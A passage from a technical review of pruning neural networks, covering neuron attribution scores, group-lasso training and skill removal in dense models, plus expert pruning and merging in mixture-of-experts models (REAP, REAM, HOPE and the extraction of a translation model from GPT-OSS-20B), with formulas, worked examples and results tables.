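$$a_g = \Big| \sum_{i \in g} d_i \cdot (0 - \theta_i) \Big|$$

The group *g* contains all the weights θ of one neuron, and *d* is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Deleting a weight changes it from θ to 0, and multiplying that change by the slope estimates the effect on the loss. For a neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and slopes of 0.1 and 0.3, the estimated change in the loss is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. One calculation of the slopes covers every neuron in the model.

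Optimal Brain Damage, the pruning method from 1989, dropped this slope term and kept the curvature, because slopes vanish at a minimum of the error. The attribution score instead uses only the slope. This can work because Michaud and colleagues measure the slopes on the narrow data alone, and the weights of a general model are seldom exactly at a minimum for one kind of text. But a slope predicts the effects of small changes best, and deleting a neuron can be a large change. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the logarithms of the estimated and measured scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the estimate is almost useless for those dimensions.

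They also tried to make networks easier to prune by training them further on the skill to be kept, with a penalty called the group lasso:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The square root gives the length of a neuron's weight vector, so the penalty is the sum of these lengths over all neurons, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the squared weights of two neurons add up to 50. If the total is split equally, each neuron has a length of 5 and the penalty is 10. If it is all in one neuron, the penalty is only about 7.1. The penalty therefore encourages training to concentrate the weights in fewer neurons and shrink the others to zero. A penalty on the plain sum of squares would be 50 in both cases, so it would not have this effect.

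### Two skills in one network

To test pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six atomic tasks, A to F, each with its own three task bits, and on two composite tasks, ABC and DEF. The tasks formed two small skill trees, and the aim was to keep ABC and remove DEF. The trained network they plotted was densely connected with no obvious structure, and some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both trees, even though the trees shared no task bits and could have used separate neurons.

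Accuracy on ABC fell quickly as they deleted the neurons with the lowest scores for it. Another 1,000 steps of training on ABC restored accuracy, even at higher levels of pruning. A new network could not have learned the composite from scratch in so few steps, so part of the mechanism must have survived.

They then pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore ABC to 98% accuracy. They could often restore some of DEF as well, although they had chosen the neurons for ABC alone. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. In some networks this pruning removed DEF beyond recovery, while in others with the same task and number of neurons it did not.

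The group lasso penalty made the outcome of pruning depend much less on chance. After 10,000 steps of training on ABC with the penalty, the connections were sparse, and Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing ABC. They could no longer restore DEF at any level of pruning.

### Even digits and Python files

The next test used the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the skill to keep. The parent had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and an accuracy of 98.7%. Michaud and colleagues made small networks in four ways: by training from scratch, by distillation, by pruning with the group lasso, and by pruning on attribution scores and then retraining. They counted the neurons and training examples that each method needed to reach 97% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Both forms of pruning beat distillation and training from scratch, and pruning also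 produced the smallest networks. Neither of those other methods could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The group lasso needed careful tuning, and it often worked best to prune quickly and recover the lost accuracy afterwards.

Michaud and colleagues chose to keep Llama-3.2-1B's skill at predicting the next token in Python files. Deleting neurons by attribution score raised the loss quickly. Training with the group lasso beforehand made the loss rise more slowly but slightly reduced the unpruned model's performance. Pruning without the group lasso and then retraining on Python was more efficient overall. They used this simpler method to remove 50–95% of the neurons and 50–90% of the dimensions of the residual stream. They compared the results with new networks of nine sizes, some trained on Python from scratch and others distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given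 size and loss, the pruned models needed far less training data.

They describe this result as tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model's size. The comparison also counts only new data. A pruned model inherits weights that Meta had already trained at great expense, whereas a distilled student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's predictions. The result is useful to someone who already has a general model, as is usual, but it doesn't mean a small Python model is cheap to train from scratch.

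Michaud and colleagues then deleted components at random instead of by attribution score. The randomly pruned model was worse at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one pair of runs, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. By step 5,365 of retraining, the model pruned by attribution score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

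If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons, random deletion would have destroyed half of them, and the model that kept them should have stayed ahead. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features do not seem to sit in separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least not in any that attribution scores can identify. The qualification matters because the scores were nearly uninformative for the residual stream, so part of the targeted cut was close to random. Python is also a broad target, because Python files contain English comments, names and numbers, and a model needs much of its general ability to predict them.

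Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the pruned digit networks or the pruned Llama outside the target domain. It is therefore unknown how narrow these models are. The digit networks might still recognise a 7 after a little retraining, and the Llama model, pruned for Python, might retain a good deal of chemistry knowledge.

### Before and after retraining

The finding on random pruning seems to conflict with *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* by Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026). They used Qwen2.5 models already specialised in mathematics or code. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the specialty than on reading questions and everyday dialogue, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer. This preserved more accuracy than random deletion in all four models at every pruning level they tried, from 5% to 35%. When they deleted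 the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the specialty, performance collapsed completely.

The two studies measured the effects of pruning at different times. Siam and colleagues compared targeted with random pruning immediately after the cut. Michaud and colleagues also saw an advantage for targeted pruning at that point, and in Llama it disappeared only with retraining. The collapse shows that the deleted neurons were necessary for the task, but not that they were sufficient for it or that no other skill used them.

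Siam and colleagues did retrain their selectively pruned models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining, on school mathematics problems or short programming exercises:

| MLP neurons deleted | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
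| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Cuts damaged larger models less, and damage grew faster once more than 15–20% of neurons were removed. Accuracy does not measure all of this damage. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model repeated itself or failed to stop in 99.7% of its answers, though about 69% of the answers were still correct. Retraining reduced the rate of such failures to 23%.

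Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for specialisation at a coarser scale. They pruned three models of the Llama-2 family separately for each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived. They had ChatGPT label the questions with the skills required, from a list of 53 that included planning and working memory. They then linked matrices that mattered for the same skills. The matrices formed communities, each with its own mix of skills. But when they grouped the skills by shared matrices, the groups matched the standard categories of cognitive science, such as memory or language, about as well as a random grouping would.

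They also tested whether the communities were useful for fine-tuning. For each community, they chose datasets that required its mix of skills and fine-tuned only the matrices in that community. Accuracy was no better than when they fine-tuned the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. A weight matrix is large and may well contain specialised neurons, and the skill labels are only as reliable as ChatGPT's judgement. Still, the pattern is the same as with Llama and Python. Pruning on different data selects different components, but the choice matters little once the model can train again.

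### Deleting the ability to code

Michaud and colleagues set out to keep one skill. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove one and keep the rest, which would be the more useful operation for a developer worried about a dangerous ability. They chose coding as a harmless stand-in. Each neuron *n* gets a score that compares its importance *I* on the data to forget with its importance on the data to retain:

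$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\mathrm{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\mathrm{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

Importance is usually the neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code scores about 6 if it averages 0.1 on other text, and about 1.2 if it averages 0.5. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons at each step and then recalculated the scores, because backup neurons can take over when others are deleted.

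Pruning OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to remove its coding ability reduced its accuracy at predicting code by about 80% and its accuracy on general text by 20%. Lighter pruning reduced the two by 35% and 5%. Similar skills were harder to separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, while an image classifier could lose its ability to recognise birds with little harm to its other abilities.

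They repeated the experiment on the two main kinds of component. An attention neuron here is one dimension of what an attention head produces before the result returns to the residual stream. The table gives the widest gap they achieved between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text:

| Model | Deleting feed-forward neurons | Deleting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
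| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Deleting entire attention heads was less selective than either. In three of the four models, the feed-forward layers were more specific to a task than the attention layers, which seem to do more general work. The exception, Pythia, is also the only one of the four trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over spare neurons and make it harder to remove. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised, and propose adding it to attention layers as well. The evidence for this effect is thin, because it rests on one exception among four models that also differ in other ways. Gradient routing is a more direct approach, in which developers decide during training which weights each kind of data may change.

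Pochinkov and Schoots also used their method to reduce toxic language. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of its comments that were toxic from 3.5% to 0.3% and only slightly reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons cut the share from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

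The method needs a dataset that captures the unwanted ability, and nobody has one for many dangerous abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to be more likely to eradicate a behaviour than methods that only hide it. Because retraining language models is expensive, they did not check how quickly a pruned model could relearn to code. In the parity networks, a little retraining often restored a skill that pruning seemed to have removed, so a drop in accuracy right after pruning is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

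### Custom models without retraining

Choosing the right neurons should matter most to users who can't retrain. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Cus-Prun, a method designed for these users. (An expert here is a whole model, unlike the experts in an MoE layer.) The user names a language, a domain and a task, such as German, medicine and question answering. Cus-Prun runs German documents on many subjects through the model and lists the neurons whose removal barely changes their layer's output for any of those documents. It makes similar lists for medicine and question answering, then deletes only the neurons on all three lists.

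This rule is cautious. A neuron that helps with German cooking recipes survives even if it doesn't help with medical questions, because it isn't on the list of neurons irrelevant to German. The pruned model therefore keeps much more than the ability to answer German medical questions.

Zhao and colleagues removed 25% of the parameters from four models and compared Cus-Prun with three general pruning methods. LLM-Pruner deletes connected groups of weights, SliceGPT narrows the residual stream, and ShortGPT drops whole layers. Each cell gives the average score of the full model, of Cus-Prun and of the best general method:

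| Model | Three languages | Four domains | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 46.7 / 38.9 / 15.5 | 59.8 / 53.2 / 34.5 | 57.0 / 52.2 / 54.7 |
| Mistral-12B | 42.5 / 34.3 / 18.0 | 60.8 / 56.0 / 32.6 | 56.4 / 50.9 / 23.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 29.2 / 24.3 / 15.5 | 38.0 / 33.1 / 30.3 | 40.6 / 38.0 / 22.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 61.6 / 48.7 / 33.1 | 76.8 / 70.3 / 55.8 | 61.1 / 57.9 / 46.8 |

Cus-Prun did best in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. The gap was largest when the model had to write out its reasoning. On mathematics problems in three languages, Llama3-8B scored 41.2 before pruning, 30.1 after Cus-Prun, and 1.1 or less after the general methods. When Cus-Prun was combined with the deletion of some layers, it removed 45% of Llama3-8B, and the pruned model scored 50.6 on a set of specialist tests, compared with 59.7 for the full model.

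Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-Pruner without its usual retraining, which is reasonable for users who can't retrain but puts the method at a disadvantage. Two of the three rivals also cut in much larger units. Some of Cus-Prun's lead may therefore come from removing smaller units rather than from tailoring the pruning to the user's needs. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of tailoring better, because they add task data to existing pruning methods. They score each parameter once on general text and once on the task, and sort parameters into shared and exclusive groups before combining the scores. They argue that ordinary pruning preserves fluency but neglects specialised ability.

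Models pruned with Cus-Prun keep much of their general ability. A version of Mistral-12B pruned for Chinese medicine scored 48.7 on Chinese medical exam questions, 96% of the full model's 50.6. On general tests in English it scored 52.4, 88% of the full model's 59.3. This is useful to someone who just wants a smaller model, but not to a developer who wants to remove other abilities. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their pruned models can be trained further.

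### Personalities as masks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pruning to isolate personalities instead of skills. They run a small sample of text in a personality's style through the model and score each weight by its size times the average activation of its input. For each neuron, they keep the highest-scoring incoming weights and set the rest to zero. The pattern of kept and deleted weights is called a mask. Making a mask takes minutes and requires no training, and a user can change the model's personality by applying a different mask to the same parent model.

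Many of their tests use the Myers–Briggs types, which sort people by four pairs of traits, such as introverted or extraverted. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a validated psychological test, but it gives each personality a score on four scales. With 60% of the weights deleted, their more elaborate scoring method produced the intended type 75% of the time, and the simple one 44%. They also made masks for behaviours such as seeking power or wealth, and added a contrastive version that assigns each weight to whichever of two opposite behaviours uses it more. On Llama-3-8B, the best masks scored 60.5% for power-seeking and 69.5% for wealth-seeking, compared with 45.5% and 47.5% for instructions in a prompt, and 69.5% and 71.5% for fine-tuning.

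The subnetworks for opposite Myers–Briggs traits largely overlap, with masks that differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. The differences were slightly larger in the MLP blocks than in the attention layers, in line with what Pochinkov and Schoots found for coding. Ye and colleagues report that the masks lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by at most 1.6 percentage points. However, their unpruned model scored only 37.8% on this test, where guessing gives 25%, which left little room for a drop. Zhao and colleagues, who put five worked examples in the prompt, measured 63.1% for the same model.

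To find out which deletions mattered, Ye and colleagues restored one weight matrix at a time. Llama-3-8B normally tests as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging). Under the mask for INFP, which is introverted and perceiving instead, it gave 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones. Restoring an attention matrix changed little in the first layer and in most others. Restoring one matrix in an early MLP block reversed the result, to 6 perceiving and 13 judging answers, and also shifted the other three scales. Restoring one in a later MLP block gave 9 perceiving and 10 judging answers. No single matrix brought back the parent's whole personality. Ye and colleagues conclude that the new personality depends on changes spread over several MLP blocks, all of them necessary but none sufficient alone.

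The test shows that deleting those particular weights changed the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the parent already contained an INFP part, since removing more than half of a network's weights could alter its manner in many ways. The masks for different types act as partial controls for one another, because they are nearly identical and still produce different answers. But Ye and colleagues compared their masks only with prompts, retrieved examples and fine-tuning, and not with random masks of the same size, the kind of control that cast doubt on Llama's Python neurons.

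## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is already divided into parts, so an engineer can delete whole experts and their router entries without changing the rest of the model. The main benefit is lower memory use.

### What merging loses

Until 2025, the evidence seemed to favour merging experts over removing them. Merging replaces several experts with one, usually by averaging their weights, and had kept more accuracy than pruning on multiple-choice tests. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) argued in *REAP the Experts* that pruning is better for models that have to write text. Most of the team works at Cerebras, which makes AI chips.

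Their argument starts with two experts, *a* and *b*. For each token, the router gives them weights *r* and they produce outputs *F*. Their joint contribution to the layer can be written as a total weight times a mixture:

$$r_a F_a + r_b F_b = R\,\big(m F_a + (1-m) F_b\big), \qquad R = r_a + r_b,\quad m = \frac{r_a}{R}$$

The share *m* that goes to expert *a* changes from token to token, because the router responds to the text. Merging replaces the pair with a single expert that has a fixed mix α, and the standard methods give this expert the combined weight *R*. The average squared difference between the original and the merged contribution is then

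$$E_{merge} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R^2\,(m-\alpha)^2\,\lVert F_a - F_b\rVert^2\,\big]$$

No value of α brings this to zero unless the two experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion.

Suppose expert *a* outputs 10 and expert *b* outputs 2. On one token the router gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.1, so together they contribute 4.2. On another it gives them 0.1 and 0.4, so they contribute 1.8. The best merged expert outputs 6 and gets a weight of 0.5 both times, so it contributes 3.0 to each token and is wrong by 1.2 on both.

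Deleting expert *b* instead removes contributions of 0.2 and 0.8. The router then promotes the next-best expert, *c*, which adds an output of its own, and it may rescale the remaining weights. Lasby and colleagues treat the rescaling as minor and bound the error from the swap:

$$\lVert r_b F_b - r'_c F_c \rVert \le r_b\,\big(\lVert F_b\rVert + \lVert F_c\rVert\big)$$

This error arises only on tokens for which the router would have chosen *b*, and it does not grow with the variability of the mix. The surviving experts keep their own weights. Pruning can be the worse choice if the deleted expert is very important, and Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in every case. Their derivation also treats averaging two experts' weights as if it averaged their outputs, which is only roughly true of non-linear networks. They expect pruning to have the advantage in models with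 many small experts, where each weight *r* is small and the router varies its mixtures a lot.

They looked for the effect in Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba with 128 experts per layer. They plotted the experts' average outputs along the two directions in which those outputs varied most. Pruning left the surviving experts' outputs in place, while merging contracted the outputs towards the centre, about fivefold in the first layer and far more in late layers, where experts are more specialised. The contraction was weaker in models with few, large experts, such as Mixtral, which has eight per layer.

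### Scoring experts

If the error from deleting an expert depends on its router weight and the size of its output, the experts to delete are those for which the product is small. Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning, or REAP, averages this product over the set *T* of calibration tokens on which expert *e* runs:

$$S_e = \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e} r_e(t)\,\lVert F_e(t)\rVert$$

Three invented experts show how the choice differs from a simple count of how often each one runs. The calibration sample has 1,000 tokens, and each expert has the same router weight and output size whenever it is active:

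| Expert | Tokens on which it runs | Router weight | Output size | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |

A frequency count deletes C first because C runs on only 20 tokens. REAP deletes A first because A adds little even when the router selects it. Expert activation norm (EAN) sums output sizes over all tokens, which gives 1,000 for A, 600 for B and 100 for C, so it also deletes C first.

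Summed over the whole sample, C contributes 40 units of weighted output and A contributes 100, so deleting C would change less in total. Keeping C, as REAP does, reflects a judgement that an expert that is used rarely but contributes a lot each time may be a specialist that some later text will need. Engineers have also used REAP to rank experts when building nested models, which hold several sizes in one set of weights.

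### Half the experts removed

Lasby and colleagues removed 25% or 50% of the experts from each layer of models with 21 billion to a trillion weights, without retraining. To choose which experts to remove, they used data that resembled the test, such as programming exercises for code. The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed. M-SMoE and HC-SMoE merge experts.

| Method | Code | Mathematics | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
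|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| REAP | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
| EAN | 53.0 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 49.3 |
| Frequency | 45.2 | 86.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| M-SMoE | 39.7 | 83.1 | 72.5 | 45.1 |
| HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

REAP lost 1.7 points on code, while the merging methods lost 16 and 19. The two simpler pruning rules did slightly better than REAP on mathematics, and M-SMoE did slightly better on creative writing. HC-SMoE did best on multiple choice but could barely write a story.

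The largest tests used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model, and Kimi-K2, a general model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. SWE-Bench asks a model to fix real faults in software projects. Each score is again for half the experts removed:

| Model and test | Full model | REAP | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-Bench | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
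| Qwen3-Coder, tool use | 69.0 | 67.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K2, code | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2, SWE-Bench | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2, tool use | 66.6 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

With REAP, neither model lost more than two percentage points on code or SWE-Bench. Kimi-K2's other abilities declined much more. Its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, although the calibration data included examples of tool use.

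Frequency-based pruning destroyed both models' ability to program, so rarely used experts can evidently be indispensable. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of frequency-based pruning on another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, to the removal of a single "super expert". Such experts produce extremely large activations, and deleting them is catastrophic.

### Why multiple-choice tests favoured merging

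In a standard multiple-choice test, the tester feeds in the question with each possible answer and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert may be good enough for this. To write a program, however, a model has to generate hundreds of tokens in a row, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When they compared pruned and merged versions of Qwen3-30B with the original, the predictions of both started close to the original's, but those of the merged models diverged faster as the text grew longer. The merged models also produced more repetitive text.

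The gap between the two kinds of test can be extreme. In one experiment, Lasby and colleagues used EAN, calibrated on general web text, to remove a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts. The pruned model scored 71.3% on multiple choice, compared with 72.1% for the full model, but zero on code. Ali and colleagues found the same pattern with a method that replaces each deleted expert with its average output. After they removed a quarter of the experts, their models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5–65% of their score on school mathematics problems and at most 17% of their score on code.

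Multiple-choice questions and written answers also seem to depend on different parts of a model. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for each format on similar content. The two sets overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. A test in one format may therefore miss damage to neurons that matter for the other.

The zero score on code was partly due to the calibration data, which contained too little code to identify the experts needed for programming. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, REAP scored 54.1% on code when calibrated on programming exercises and 21.7% when calibrated on web text. On multiple choice, it scored 50.3% with programming exercises and 58.0% with web text. HC-SMoE, which groups experts by the similarity of their outputs rather than ranking them by importance, scored 44.9% on code when calibrated on web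 text, about twice REAP's score. The advantage of pruning therefore depends on knowing what the model will be used for.

### Later tests of REAP

The case against merging rests on the combined weight *R*, which a merging method can avoid. *REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) ranks experts by the REAP score, keeps the best ones as centres and blends the others into them. Each merged expert uses only its centre's router weight. When each method removed a quarter of the experts from a later version of Qwen3-30B, REAM averaged 69.8 on six tests of written answers and REAP averaged 68.6, compared with 70.9 for the full model. The REAM and REAP figures each use the best of ten calibration mixtures. Both methods depended heavily on the mixture, and REAP's code scores fell almost to zero when the mixture contained no code.

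Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared REAP and REAM on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, where they work. They used the same Qwen3 model and Nvidia's Nemotron. REAP did significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. With a quarter of Qwen3's experts removed, REAP kept 93.6% of the full model's score on two writing tasks, and REAM kept 62.5%. With half removed, even REAP kept only 70.3% of Qwen3's score and 42.8% of Nemotron's, though the full Nemotron was already poor at one of the tasks. By contrast, *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the two methods close at 25% removal, where REAP lost 5.31 points and REAM 6.05.

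The writing failures at Hostinger mostly involved form. One task required an email template written as a web page inside a structured data file. After REAP removed half of Qwen3's experts, the templates that passed every format check scored 76.5 out of 100, close to the full model's 79.2. But only 59% of templates passed, down from 89%, because the layouts broke on narrow screens, the data files were invalid or the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. In another task, pruned models copied the English words "This domain" from the instructions and then continued in Indonesian or Spanish.

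After an expert is deleted, software can rescale the remaining router weights to add up to one or leave them unchanged. Ali and colleagues found that the better choice is usually the one used in training. Rescaling lowered performance by 0.8–8.5 points in two models trained without it.

Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, question the practice of scoring experts one at a time. The router picks several experts for each token, and some pairs occur together far more often than chance would predict. For a set *P* of deleted experts, their method, HOPE, tries to minimise the average over tokens of

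$$Z(t) = \Big(\sum_{e \in P} r_e(t)\,\lVert F_e(t)\rVert\Big)^2$$

REAP's score leaves out interactions between pairs of experts, as Optimal Brain Damage did in 1989 for pairs of individual weights. Suppose two experts each contribute 1 whenever they run. If they run on different tokens, deleting both gives a *Z* of 1 on each token, for a total of 2. If they run on the same token, *Z* is 2 squared, or 4. REAP gives each expert a score of 1 in either case.

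In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, the average interaction between two experts was a third as large as an average expert's own term. With 40–50% of experts removed, HOPE scored higher than REAP in every test on software tasks, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most. The difference was smaller when fewer experts were removed, and also on simple recall of facts.

For someone who only wants a smaller file, storing the weights at lower precision is a better first step than deleting experts. Lasby and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and the smaller model scored 80.5% on a set of programming tests. Removing half the experts with REAP cut the model only to half its size, and it scored 78.0%. Combining the two methods cut it to an eighth of its size with a score of 77.6%, whereas a model cut to that size with 2-bit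 weights alone scored 28.6%.

### Cutting a translator out of GPT-OSS-20B

REAP was meant to produce a smaller but still capable programming model. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, tried to keep only translation and removed up to seven-eighths of the experts. Their main parent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers of 32 experts and runs four experts per layer for each token. They expected translation to be separable because it needs little mathematics or factual knowledge. Earlier research had also found that language-specific processing happens mostly in the first and last few layers.

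To choose the experts, they had the model translate passages between English and four other languages: German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They recorded the router weights over the instruction, the passage and the translation, and scored each expert by its routing mass, the average weight over all *N* tokens:

$$M_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_e(t)$$

Routing mass counts a token as zero if the expert does not run on it, so frequent use raises an expert's score. REAP excludes frequency by design. The invented experts A, B and C have routing masses of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.008. Pruning by routing mass therefore removes C first, whereas REAP would remove it last. Martin and colleagues call experts like A workhorses and suspect that their small, frequent contributions keep the output stable. They also suspect that REAP gives too much weight to the size of an expert's output, because later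 layers normalise their inputs.

The method doesn't remove the same number of experts from every layer. It compares how the router distributes its weights for English and for the other language, and measures the difference as a divergence *d* between 0 and 1. Layers where the two differ most keep the most experts. Each layer ℓ first receives the minimum of four, and the remaining places, *B* in total, go out in proportion to the divergence:

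$$c_\ell = 4 + B\,\frac{d_\ell}{\sum_j d_j}$$

For example, if three layers may keep 24 experts in total and each first receives four, 12 places are left. If the layers' divergences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, they get 6, 2 and 4 more experts, for totals of 10, 6 and 8. The full method also rounds the results and caps each layer at its original 32 experts.

### A threshold, then collapse

The next table shows what happened without any retraining. The scores come from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, and a malformed or missing translation counts as zero. They are averages over the four languages in both directions:

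| Experts removed | Routing mass, uneven across layers | Routing mass, even | REAP, even | Random, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 25% | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.872 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.801 | 0.377 |
| 62.5% | 0.818 | 0.774 | 0.626 | 0.078 |
| 69% | 0.753 | 0.706 | 0.347 | 0.013 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| 81% | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
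| 87.5% | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing half the experts lowered the score by only 0.019. As the share removed rose from 69% to 81%, the score fell from 0.753 to 0.223, and at 87.5% every output was an error. Such a threshold may help explain why tests run alongside EMO, an MoE model trained to be divided, found that ordinary MoE models break when experts are removed.

Routing mass clearly beat REAP in this model. But in Qwen3-30B, REAP did better at high pruning levels, though only after every method had lost much of its quality.

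The collapse was largely a failure to complete the task. GPT-OSS reasons in writing before it answers, and heavily pruned versions reasoned in endless loops, broke the output format or never gave a final translation. These failures resemble the broken templates and runaway answers at Hostinger. When the pruned versions did produce a translation, it could still score well, but those may have been the easier passages, so the scores don't prove that the underlying skill was intact.

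Up to the threshold, the selection also worked for material that had not been used to make it. A model pruned using all four languages kept its quality in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin about as well as in the original four. On specialised texts, including European Commission documents in German and technical writing in Bengali, quality declined along much the same curve as on the general passages. Choosing experts using only translations out of English also preserved translation into English.

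### Recovery training and a purpose-built rival

Martin and colleagues then applied recovery training to a version pruned for several languages at once. They trained the pruned model on the full parent's translations of 10,000 English passages, a form of distillation. The scores below are averages over German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin in both directions, so they are not directly comparable with those in the previous table. The FLoRes test passages come from the same collection as the calibration passages, but from a separate part of it. WMT24++ is an independent test.

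| Model | Weights | Recovery training | FLoRes | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, complete | 20.9 billion | – | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| 50% of experts removed | 11.3 billion | no | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| 69% removed | 7.8 billion | no | 0.859 | 0.734 |
| 69% removed | 7.8 billion | yes | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| 75% removed | 6.6 billion | yes | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| 87.5% removed | 4.2 billion | yes | 0.871 | 0.747 |
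| TranslateGemma-4B | 4.3 billion | – | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | – | 0.918 | 0.784 |

With 87.5% of the experts removed, recovery training turned a model that failed on every input into a usable translator. The model was no longer sparse, because each layer had four experts left and all four ran on every token. Most of the remaining loss was in translation out of English, where the FLoRes score fell from 0.926 to 0.812, compared with a drop from 0.958 to 0.930 for translation into English. Writing well in a language other than English seems to need more of the network than understanding it.

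In the table, the model with 75% of its experts removed performs worse than its parent by about 0.04 on both tests, although the abstract describes it as having recovered the parent's performance. Separate recovery runs for Egyptian Arabic and Bengali almost eliminated malformed output but left a larger gap in quality.

TranslateGemma-4B, which Google adapted for translation, is about the size of the smallest extract but scores well above it, and even beats the complete GPT-OSS-20B on both tests. NLLB-200, an older and smaller translation model, also beats the smallest extract. The comparison is uneven because Google's model had far more training for translation than 10,000 examples. But a user who needs a translator of this size and can download TranslateGemma has little reason to extract one from GPT-OSS. Extraction is more attractive for a skill that has no purpose-built model, or as a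 starting point for longer training.

Removing experts saves only memory. Removing 87.5% of the experts from GPT-OSS reduced its GPU memory use from 41.7 to 10.5 gibibytes. Each token still passed through four experts per layer, so expert computation per token stayed the same.

### Spare capacity and specialised experts

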